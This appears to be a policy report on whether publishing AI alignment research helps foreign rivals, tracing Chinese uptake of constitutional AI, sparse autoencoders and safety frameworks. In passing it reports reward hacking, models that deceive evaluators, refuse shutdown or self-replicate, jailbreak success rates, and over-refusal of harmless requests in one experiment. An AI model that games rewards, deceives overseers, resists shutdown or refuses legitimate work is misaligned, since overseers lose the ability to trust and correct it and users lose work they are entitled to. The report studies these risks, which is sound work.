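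It is hard to say how a Chinese developer would respond to published alignment research. If a shortage of chips limits what it can build, it may already be near that limit and have little room to speed up. But RAND says safety research has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would give the developer more room.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, analyse a similar race between two states. They find that when the states are not already using the riskiest technologies, risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer.

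A hypothetical example shows how publishing a safety method could increase the risk of disaster. A company must choose between a cautious system, with a 40% chance of winning the market and a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and a powerful one, with a 50% chance of winning and a 12% chance of disaster. The company considers a disaster twice as bad as winning is good. The powerful system adds 10 percentage points to both the chance of winning and the risk of disaster, so the company chooses the cautious one. Then someone publishes a method that cuts the powerful system's risk to 6%. The added risk is now 4 points, which the company counts as 8, less than the 10-point gain in its chance of winning. It switches to the powerful system, and the risk of disaster rises from 2% to 6%. If the method had cut the powerful system's risk to 1%, the company would still have switched, but the risk of disaster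 would have fallen from 2% to 1%.

The next example, also invented, adds the leader's reaction. In it, the two developers' risks are independent, so a disaster at one doesn't change the chance of a disaster at the other. If the leader's risk is *L* and the rival's is *R*, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *L*)(1 − *R*).

| Situation | Leader's risk | Rival's risk | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|
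| Before publication | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| The rival adopts the published method | 5% | 6% | 10.7% |
| The rival then speeds up | 5% | 9% | 13.6% |
| The leader feels pressed and speeds up too | 7% | 9% | 15.4% |

Publication at first cuts the joint risk by nearly 4 percentage points. The rival then gives up three-quarters of its safety gain to move faster, but the world is still slightly safer than before publication. Publication makes the world less safe overall only when the leader also takes more risk. With the leader's risk at 7%, publication helps only if the rival's risk ends below about 8.1%.

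The leader's reaction therefore matters as much as the rival's. If the rival's risk is 9%, the benefit of publishing disappears once the leader's risk passes about 6%. A leader that publishes its own method has some control over the outcome because it can choose not to speed up afterward, though its domestic competitors may make this difficult.

The table also assumes that the two developers' failures are independent. If both relied on the same published safeguard, a single flaw could cause both to fail. If each developer's individual risk stayed the same, the chance of at least one disaster would then be somewhat lower than in the table, but the chance of two would be higher.

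The models can't be used to estimate how often risk compensation would go this far, because their results follow from assumptions rather than from what developers have done. Modeling Cooperation observes that safety measures such as seatbelts and bicycle helmets usually lose some, but not all, of their benefit to risk compensation. Competition may make AI different, but the group still considers it "highly unlikely" in practice that a safety improvement would increase total risk, because in the model this requires quite restrictive assumptions. The first invented example produces this result by giving the company only two choices. A real developer could choose something in between, and would probably give up its extra safety gradually.

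Two newer models give the critics a little more support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the danger of a disaster. The firms can keep racing indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Safety research that moved them from high risk to low could therefore remove a reason to slow down. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy describes another model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, in which firms cannot use the same resources for both speed and safety. A rival that could use published safety methods might therefore move its own safety researchers to other work. Neither model is specifically about publication, so both of these possible effects are inferences.

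In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what their opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The response to opponents' behaviour makes the leader's reaction in the worked example more believable. But the experiment also gives a reason to publish. If a laggard is reckless because it is behind, research that helps it catch up might make it more careful. The experiment did not test whether people take more risks after receiving a safeguard, and volunteers in a simple game may behave differently from companies or governments.

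### What a rival would discover alone

All of these arguments for restriction are weaker if RAND is right that China's researchers would eventually make most of the same discoveries themselves.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept this argument when the rival could make the discovery itself. They reject a similar argument researchers often use, that some other group will publish the result anyway, because if everyone reasons this way, everyone publishes. They think researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do. A single interpretability paper might save a Chinese laboratory only a few weeks, but if all American companies published such work, it could save the laboratory much more time.

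GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, shows why it is hard to judge whether others would have discovered a published method on their own. In 2019 OpenAI announced the model but at first withheld the largest versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version that year to show that a malicious group could do the same and that withholding the model was therefore futile. But the students already knew that the method worked and had OpenAI's description of it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that many groups may be able to rebuild a system from a paper, while very few outside the AI research community could have had the original idea. The case is therefore good evidence that a company can't protect a model for long after explaining how to build it, but much weaker evidence that rivals would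 have thought of the method themselves.

Neither RAND nor Shevlane and Dafoe measure how long rediscovery takes, which probably varies a lot between developers. China's best laboratories may be able to work out most alignment methods without help, which would put them outside the Goldilocks zone. A smaller company or a criminal group may be well inside it. Keeping a paper secret could then do little to slow the strongest rival while significantly hindering weaker developers, including some who would have used the paper to make their models safer.

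How long knowledge stays secret also affects whether the leader can get something in return for it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the lagging developer sometimes agrees not to pursue one kind of technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. Both sides keep the bargain because it serves their interests. A company that publishes everything has nothing left to offer. But a secret is worth little in a negotiation if the other side expects to discover it within a few months.

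## Alignment methods and interpretability tools in foreign hands

The arguments for and against publishing both assume that foreign developers use what they read. If a Chinese company never adopts an American safety method, publishing the method makes the company's models neither safer nor stronger. Several Chinese developers describe their training in enough detail to check this assumption.

A citation shows only that someone abroad knew about the work, and researchers often cite papers as background. A reproduction shows that they could also make the method work. Use in a released model is the best evidence of adoption, because the method has then affected a system that the public can use, but it doesn't show how much the method helped or whether the developer kept it for the next version. A developer that uses a method without mentioning it leaves no evidence.

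Training from feedback and sparse autoencoders are the two techniques with the clearest trail from American to Chinese developers.

### How feedback trains a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's choices between two answers train a separate model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores into a predicted choice:

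P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

Here *r*A and *r*B are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. If they keep choosing B, training lowers A's score and raises B's.

The language model then answers many new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so with enough training the language model can learn to give answers that score well without being good. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers try to limit it by penalising the language model when its outputs differ too much from those it produced before this training.

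Collecting human choices is slow and expensive. In 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method that replaces some of those choices with a model's judgements of answers, based on a written list of principles.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) shows how a written document can become a training signal. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into a list of behaviours to score, such as overstating certainty, facilitating harmful acts and giving overly harsh feedback. Each item has a definition, a scoring scale, the passage it came from and advice for the grader. Overly soft feedback is a separate item, because an answer can avoid being too harsh without being too soft. The total reward is a weighted sum, so a developer who cares more about overconfidence can increase the weight on that item.

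This makes constitutional AI unusually easy to copy. A foreign developer can read the principles, keep the ones it likes and replace the others.

### Feedback training at DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models with open weights, provides the clearest case of a borrowed alignment method in a released model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) cites Anthropic's 2022 paper and describes using "the constitutional AI approach" for questions whose answers software can't check, unlike those in much of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek-V3's own votes on the quality of answers served as feedback for its training. DeepSeek reported "notable alignment effects" and much better results in subjective evaluations.

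An American alignment method therefore reached a major Chinese model within about two years, with no agreement between the companies or their governments. This is strong evidence that the method spread, but weak evidence that it made the model safer, because DeepSeek's account doesn't list the principles it used, and better subjective evaluations could mean that the answers were clearer or more pleasant to read.

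The company's next major model used feedback more directly for safety. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A version published in *Nature* that September credits the 2017 work in which Christiano and colleagues trained models on human preferences, and the 2022 paper in which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the technique to language models.

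To train the helpfulness model, the team used DeepSeek-V3 to compare pairs of answers. It compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order, because a judge can be biased towards whichever comes first. The team averaged the results and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. For the safety model, the team collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe" according to written guidelines.

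R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a final answer. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, but the safety model scored the reasoning too. R1 could therefore lose reward for working out how to make an explosive, even if it left the instructions out of its answer.

However, the team used these preference scores only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, describes R1 as lacking extensive safety training and reports some evidence that it was substantially less safe than V3. Both accounts can be true, since a developer can adopt a safety method without using it enough. DeepSeek also credits part of its service's safety to a separate risk control system, which people running the downloaded model themselves may not have.

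For questions without a checkable answer, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the original design's separate reward model with the language model itself, which reasons about each answer using a written rubric. Training improves its judging and its answers together. DeepSeek's engineers say this needs only a small amount of human annotation and performs better.

The new method still resembles constitutional AI, because a model judges answers against written criteria. But resemblance doesn't prove borrowing, and borrowing gets harder to trace as a technique becomes standard, because engineers eventually stop citing the paper that introduced it. Citation counts will therefore tend to miss some of the most widespread methods.

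Searches for Chinese reports that mention alignment can also count too much. The abstract of *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, says that a new training system will "advance model alignment and autonomy". The system makes training more efficient by separating the step in which the model writes answers from the step in which it learns from them. This may well help developers align models, but it would also help them train models for almost any other purpose. A search would still count *GLM-5* as readily as R1's 106,000 safety prompts.

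### How a sparse autoencoder works

Interpretability tools spread differently because they usually have to be rebuilt for each model. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so a sparse autoencoder describes each list with a few features, such as one for French or one for insults.

In its classic form, training minimises the sum of two quantities:

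loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*f*ᵢ|

The activation is *x*, and *x̂* is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it from the features. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second term penalises using many features or using them strongly, where *f*ᵢ is the strength of each feature and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

An invented example with only two numbers shows the trade-off. The activation is (4.1, 3), and the autoencoder has three features with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.8, 0.6). With λ at 0.1, two possible descriptions compare as follows:

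| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 4.1 and B at 3 | (4.1, 3) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| C at 5 | (4, 3) | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The description using A and B is exact, but the one using C has a lower loss because it needs only one feature. If C is strong whenever the text is in French, researchers can call it a French feature. They can also strengthen or weaken C while the model is running, which is called steering, and see how the output changes.

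Real autoencoders are much larger. Alibaba's Qwen team trained autoencoders with about 65,000 features for one model with activations of 4,096 numbers. The team used a newer "Top-k" design, which enforces sparsity by allowing only the *k* strongest features to be active at a time, with *k* set to 50 or 100.

### From Gemma Scope to Qwen-Scope

Anthropic and an independent group of researchers published influential work on sparse autoencoders for language models in 2023. The next year, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large public set of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Groups working on other models had to train their own.

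In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai trained 256 autoencoders covering every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a model from the American company Meta (He, Shu et al., 2024, *Llama Scope*). They modified the Top-k design and released both the autoencoders and their training software, partly so that other researchers wouldn't have to repeat the work. This is clear evidence that a Chinese university reproduced the technique and improved it.

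The Qwen team went further in May 2026 with *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), releasing autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen models. The team credited earlier researchers for specific parts of its training recipe. It used an extra training term from a 2024 OpenAI paper to reduce the number of "dead" features, which never become active, and a method from publicly available software to filter out extreme activations that make training unstable. These details are better evidence of uptake than a citation in an introduction, because they show that the team used the published methods in its own work.

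Most of Qwen-Scope covers base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into assistants. In June 2026, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* announced a set of sparse autoencoders for the assistant versions of three Qwen3 models. It describes Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope as successive contributions to a shared research infrastructure.

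Deng and colleagues also used the features to change how models behave. Qwen models sometimes switch into Chinese, Russian or Korean in the middle of an answer in another language. The team found that the feature for the unwanted language grew stronger just before the switch, so they penalised that feature during training. In one small model, unwanted switches to Chinese fell from 0.81% of answers to 0.22%, and switches to Korean fell to zero in the test. In a larger model the rate for Chinese fell only from 0.96% to 0.66%.

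Another experiment, on safety, drew on Anthropic's work on circuit tracing. An autoencoder can show which features are active, but not how one affects another. Circuit tracing follows these effects through the model from question to answer, and Anthropic has released tools for this. A 2025 Anthropic study using the technique suggested that a model has some concept of harmful content before safety training, and that the training then connects this concept to a refusal.

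The Qwen team cited this finding from Anthropic and designed a way to look for harmful concepts that safety training had missed. A language model first rated which features were relevant to safety, and the team checked which of those no existing training example activated. The team then had a language model write requests that expressed the missing concepts, including disguised versions like those people use to get around a model's safeguards, and kept only the requests that activated the intended feature. This is evidence that Anthropic's finding spread, though the team didn't need Anthropic's tools to use it.

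The table shows the main results for Qwen3-8B. Every version had the same general training, and only the safety examples differed. Overall accuracy is the average share of harmful and harmless requests that the model handled correctly.

| Safety examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
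| 4,000 existing, 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 chosen by feature | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

With 8,000 safety examples, the feature-based method came close to the accuracy of training on 120,000. Its entire gain in accuracy over training on 8,000 existing examples came from refusing fewer harmless requests, and it was slightly worse at stopping harmful ones. This makes the product better but doesn't immediately improve protection against misuse. The improvement still matters because a model that refuses a third of harmless requests is very annoying to use, and a developer might respond by weakening its safeguards.

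These experiments on Qwen models don't show that Alibaba trained any of its released assistants this way. There is therefore strong evidence that sparse autoencoders were reproduced and developed further, but weaker evidence that they affected the public.

The experiment also shows that safety knowledge can spread through data. Its existing examples came from WildJailbreak, a public collection of requests written by OpenAI's GPT-4 and answers written mostly by GPT-3.5, so American models supplied many of the examples that taught a Chinese model when to refuse. This can also happen by accident. Guo and colleagues say that DeepSeek-V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they hadn't sought these out. Restricting research papers would do little to stop either kind of transfer.

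### Open auditing and testing software

Software for testing models is easier to adopt than an autoencoder, which has to be retrained for each model. Inspect, the British testing platform, handles the common parts of a test by sending a set of tasks to a model, running any tools the model needs and recording the scores. Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, automates a more open-ended kind of audit. One AI model plays a user and tries many scenarios on the model being tested, and another scores the conversations for worrying behaviour such as deception.

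Inspect has spread beyond the country that produced it, since the International Network of AI Safety Institutes used it in joint testing. But the network consists of governments that had already agreed to work together, so this is little evidence of whether a rival's developers would use the software. And if a British institute uses Inspect to test a Chinese open-weight model, the software has not spread to China, though the results might be useful there.

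Private use is also hard to detect. A company has a reason to cite a method it adapts for a research paper, but it may tell nobody when it runs someone else's test before a product launch, especially if the results are bad. The best evidence would be a developer's own report naming the tool, the version and the model it tested, with enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test.

### Why some methods spread more easily

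A developer has the strongest reason to adopt an alignment method when it also improves the developer's product. Methods with a high alignment tax are therefore less likely to spread, especially if they mainly protect people who aren't customers.

The Chinese cases fit this pattern well. DeepSeek reported that constitutional AI improved subjective evaluations. DeepSeek-V4's newer method reduces the need for human annotation. The Qwen team used autoencoders to make improvements that customers would notice, stopping unwanted language switching, reducing unnecessary refusals and preventing endless repetition.

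By contrast, the Qwen team lists as future research several uses that matter more for severe risks, including monitoring a model's internal activity for deception and checking the model for hidden goals. The same autoencoders could help with both. But a company gets no immediate commercial benefit from finding that its model is deceptive, and may have to delay a launch if it does.

The Qwen experiment also gives a rough idea of the tax. Adding 8,000 existing safety examples raised the share of harmless requests refused from 3.5% to 34.5% and lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems from 79.0% to 73.7%. The mathematics score was 77.0% with the feature-based examples, but 82.6%, above the original score, with 120,000 existing examples. The tax therefore depends on how a developer trains the model and may sometimes disappear.

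Developers sometimes accept a loss in performance. R1's early training produced reasoning that mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. Guo and colleagues found that the reward slightly reduced performance, but they kept it, saying that people prefer reasoning they can follow. Readable reasoning also makes a model easier to monitor, which is why some alignment researchers recommend it. The case shows that a Chinese developer will give up a little performance for a property that also helps safety, but not that it would do so for safety alone.

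R1's safety reward model is better evidence against a purely commercial explanation, because labelling 106,000 prompts takes considerable work and refusing requests can annoy customers. A company might still train such a model to protect its reputation or satisfy regulators. Its staff may also care about preventing harm.

Funding from outside industry could support work that the market doesn't reward, but China has little of it. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, reports that independent AI safety work there has "basically no money", and estimates that Western philanthropists spend $250–600 million a year on AI safety. Chinese charities operate under Communist Party leadership and mostly support established causes such as health and education. Foreign non-profits must register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner. People in China who want to work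 on AI risk usually have to join a company, a university or a state-backed institute, where safety competes with other priorities.

Because of this shortage, Chinese groups with little money may benefit greatly from free research and tools, but fewer people have the time to adapt a method that no company wants to pay for. Publication removes the cost of inventing a method but not the cost of implementing it, which is where the alignment tax falls.

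These cases support the worry that commercial self-interest mostly spreads methods that do little to prevent severe accidents. But what companies choose to report may exaggerate the pattern. A developer has good reasons to publish a technique that improves its model's answers and to keep quiet about a filter against dangerous requests, because a detailed description could help people get around it. *DeepSeek-V4*'s table of contents has headings for Chinese writing, search and coding, but none for safety. That omission is only weak evidence that DeepSeek neglected safety, especially since it put R1's main safety results in a supplement.

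### Chinese alignment research used elsewhere

Alignment research also travels in the other direction. Safe RLHF, a method from researchers at Peking University, is among the clearest examples. It addresses a problem in ordinary feedback training, which uses a single score for both helpfulness and harm. A detailed answer to a dangerous question could outscore a polite refusal because it is so helpful.

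*Safe RLHF* (2023) separates helpfulness from harmlessness. People judge the two independently, and their judgements train a reward model for helpfulness and a "cost model" for harmlessness. Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a fixed limit. The cost model compares answers with one another and with an imaginary answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, which scores zero. An answer that scores above zero therefore counts as unsafe, whatever it is compared with.

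*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adapts this work's cost model to a simpler form of training that learns from preferences without a separate reinforcement learning stage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) reuses the original preference data, which labels helpfulness and harm separately and would have taken a great deal of human work to collect again. It aims to keep the model within the harm limit with high probability.

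*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) is an example of the outside scrutiny that supporters of openness hope for. It found that the original cost model has to give one answer a higher cost even when it compares two harmless ones, and that it can penalise particular words regardless of context. The original model gave one answer that the researchers had labelled safe a cost of 0.80 and classified it as unsafe, while their replacement gave it 0.05.

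These papers show that others reproduced, extended and corrected the Chinese research, but not that a major Western company used it in a released model. By the standard applied to Chinese developers, the evidence that Chinese research was taken up abroad is therefore weaker than the evidence that DeepSeek took up feedback training.

Foreign developers can use interpretability work more directly. Llama Scope gives Meta, and anyone else who uses Llama-3.1-8B, tools that Fudan University paid to train. The Qwen team tested its method for reducing unwanted language switching on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 as well as on its own models, so American developers already have some evidence that it would work for them. Chinese researchers also have more experience with some problems, such as models that mix Chinese and English.

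Terms of use could limit the foreign use of interpretability tools. The statement accompanying Qwen-Scope prohibits using the tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for non-scientific purposes, or to produce material that violates "socialist core values". Anyone who breaks these rules loses permission to use the tools. A Western company's lawyers might hesitate over such terms, even if the company only wanted to fix a fault in a chatbot.

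Nobody seems to have a good measure of how much alignment research crosses the border in either direction. Counts of co-authored papers miss people who only read each other's work. ChinaTalk reports that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, accounts for about one in ten papers in a database of Chinese frontier safety research kept by the organisation Concordia, but that figure measures what China produces rather than who uses it. A better count would search developers' technical reports for a sample of alignment methods and record separately whether each developer cited, reproduced or deployed them, though it would still miss private use.

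If the United States banned publication of alignment research, Americans could still read Chinese papers, but there might be fewer of them. Chinese researchers would have fewer new American results to build on, and they or their government might respond by publishing less. If the ban also covered joint work, it would end the collaborations through which researchers learn what the papers leave out. The losses would be largest in areas where each side improves on the other's published work. Llama Scope would hardly have been possible if Meta had kept its model private and American researchers had kept their autoencoders secret.

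## Safety frameworks and evaluations in foreign hands

Safety frameworks are easier to copy than training methods or sparse autoencoders, but China's leading developers have been slow to publish their own. A state-backed laboratory and a government standards committee, however, have both written detailed ones.

### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a developer names a dangerous capability, such as carrying out cyberattacks without human help, and sets a threshold beyond which ordinary safeguards would not be enough. It chooses tests that show how close a model is to the threshold and says what it will do if a model reaches it, such as adding stronger safeguards, limiting who can use the model, or stopping development.

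Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete 60% of a set of realistic cyberattacks. The developer tests its models every three months, and scores have never risen by more than 15 percentage points between tests. It therefore sets a warning level at 45% and starts preparing the safeguards when a model reaches it. A model that scores below 45% should still be below 60% at the next test.

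This can go wrong in several ways. If the testers fail to get the best performance out of the model, it may already be able to score above 60% when they record 44%. The tasks may leave out the kind of attack that matters most. An executive may overrule the result because a competitor is about to launch.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds called critical capability levels, is a current example. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced its third version in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post that the company updated in April 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's ranking of nine AI companies, the updated framework also covers manipulation, misalignment and the company's internal use of its models. But the index recommends making the thresholds measurable, and finds it unclear which internal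 body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The framework therefore looks weakest at its last step, turning test results into decisions.

Frameworks of this kind have spread beyond the United States. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. It lists twelve developers with published policies, including Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. All three had signed the Seoul commitments, which probably helped lead to their policies, and publication alone might not have been enough. None of the twelve is Chinese. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written in 2025, found that no Chinese company that signed at Seoul had fulfilled the commitments, though it also called compliance elsewhere patchy.

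The difficulty of drafting a framework can't explain this. METR (2025) published a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and put it in the public domain, so a company in Beijing could legally copy the whole document and fill in the blanks.

### The Shanghai framework

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise based in Beijing and Singapore. They released version 2.0 a year later. The table compares their approach with Google DeepMind's framework and with the Chinese government's separate AI Safety Governance Framework.

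| Part | Google DeepMind | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named danger | Severe harms, including manipulation and misalignment | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, mass persuasion, loss of control | A broad range, from faults in models to effects on society |
| Threshold | Critical capability levels | Yellow lines for early warning, red lines for unacceptable outcomes | Grades of risk |
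| Test | The company's own evaluations | Evaluations throughout a model's life, read alongside its setting and likely attackers | Left largely to standards and industry rules |
| Response | Safeguards tied to each level | Ordinary release, extra safeguards with authorisation, or restrictions on development and release | Recommended technical and management measures |
| Whom it binds | The company, by its own promise | Developers that choose to adopt it | Nobody directly, though regulators may use it as a benchmark |

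The first two columns have much the same logic, but that alone is poor evidence of copying. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) appeared five months before the Shanghai document and has almost the same name. It divides risk management into risk identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. The second version of the Shanghai framework has six stages that cover nearly the same ground. But the earlier paper's structure comes from industries with long experience of managing danger, and the Shanghai team could have used the same sources.

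One apparent change in the Shanghai framework is the weight it gives to circumstances. It considers a model's deployment environment, the threat source (who or what might cause harm) and the enabling capability together. A model that can plan a cyberattack is more worrying if criminals can download it than if only a hospital's security staff can use it. A developer that looked only at test scores would treat the two cases alike.

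*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion document by Concordia AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), provides better evidence of borrowing. It explains why the main framework needed changing for open-weight models. In the yellow zone, version 2.0 of the main framework relies on checking users' identities, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy it. These safeguards stop working once anyone can download the model.

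The companion document therefore tells developers to test what a model could do after an attacker retrains it. It cites a 2025 study in which OpenAI's researchers adapted an open-weight model for biological and cyber misuse and compared it with other models. In the cyberattack example, a model might score 35% as released but 50% after someone retrains it for hacking, so the developer would have to treat it as past the 45% warning level. The document also recommends removing hazardous material from training data, citing work by Anthropic among others, because an attacker can't recover knowledge that a model never acquired.

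Here Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has put its name to specific methods and credited the American companies that published them. This is much stronger evidence of uptake than a similar list of dangers would be, but it doesn't show that Z.ai has run the tests on its own models. Some of the knowledge probably spread through people who already knew each other, not only through publication. Concordia AI held workshops on the subject in Paris and Shanghai, the second with the research group FAR.AI, and received comments from Stephen Casper. Casper and Concordia's Oskar Galeev had both been lead writers of the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

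Tse and colleagues also use an overall judgement, which includes how well society could withstand the harm, instead of a separate pass mark for each factor. This is sensible, since a country whose DNA suppliers screen their orders can tolerate a more knowledgeable model. But it makes the threshold hard for outsiders to check, which is also the Future of Life Institute's complaint about American frameworks.

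### The government's framework

National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), a Chinese cybersecurity standards body, released version 2.0 of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. Research organisations and leading companies helped draft it, according to the Chinese state newspaper article *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025). SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the new version kept the first version's four parts (principles, risks, technical measures and guidelines) and added principles for grading risks by severity.

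Some of the dangers in the Chinese document would be familiar to an American safety researcher. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article, points to passages on AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear weapons easier to develop, and on AI that replicates itself beyond human control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, likewise see growing official concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The similarities are in subject matter, and neither article traces a passage to a particular American paper. Chinese officials could have developed the same concerns by talking to Chinese scientists.

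Company frameworks and the government's document differ more in structure than in subject matter. A company framework sets out what one developer will do when its model reaches a certain level. The government's document classifies risks and recommends measures for a whole industry, so it contains no promise by DeepSeek or Alibaba to hold back a particular model.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) replaced version 2.0 within a year. Its preface warns that AI systems are beginning to improve themselves and might develop in ways people can't predict or control. A new appendix covers AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, reports that the framework sorts risks into five grades and discusses models that deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down. The framework also treats threats to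 ideological security as AI risks, and lists supply cut-offs caused by foreign export controls among AI's inherent safety risks. Chinese officials evidently adopted the vocabulary of AI safety while adding concerns that American developers would hardly recognise as AI safety.

The framework isn't legally binding, but Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), expects regulators to use it as a benchmark. The two Chinese frameworks are also directly linked through Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Laboratory and, as ChinaTalk points out, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards. A foreign idea that his laboratory adopts could therefore reach national standards before any Chinese company takes it up.

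### The test of 18 models

Shanghai AI Laboratory applied its framework as soon as it published it, testing 18 language models in July 2025 for seven kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. It chose these risks by considering each model's capability, setting and possible attackers together, then placed the models in green, yellow or red zones.

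*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that no model crossed a red line, and that none crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were in the yellow zone. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* adds that the laboratory identified biological and chemical risks in most of the models. These must have been early warnings at most, since no model crossed a red line.

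The exercise is good evidence that a major Chinese institution can carry out dangerous-capability evaluations as well as write about them, but weaker evidence about what Chinese companies do. An outside test does not require a developer to delay a model, and the laboratory has no authority over companies whose models compete with its own.

The results also became outdated quickly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the laboratory's February update, covers five of the areas in more detail, including agents that change for the worse as they expand their own memory and tools. It also tests countermeasures. In August 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that the organisation's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The reassuring cyberattack result from 2025 is therefore not a reliable guide to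 current models.

### What Chinese developers do

The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies, three of them Chinese. Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
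| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | F | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The index found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. All three failed on risk assessment, which grades companies on the tests they have carried out, including tests for dangerous capabilities before release. Nationality doesn't explain the whole pattern, since the American company xAI also failed overall and the French company Mistral came last.

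Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms (the last column), a category that includes performance on standard safety tests and the protection of users' privacy. The two Chinese companies seem to handle everyday safety moderately well while publishing little about catastrophic risks.

The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, and its choice of indicators reflects this. The 37 indicators include whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's survey. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Z.ai answered the survey but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Two indicators can't account for a failing grade, but not answering also leaves the reviewers with less evidence on other questions. A company that has good safeguards but keeps them private out of legal caution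 would score badly.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models directly, so it depends less on what companies disclose. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* quotes CAISI's findings on R1-0528, a DeepSeek model from May 2025. The model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. When testers used standard techniques for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's models gave harmful answers 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models.

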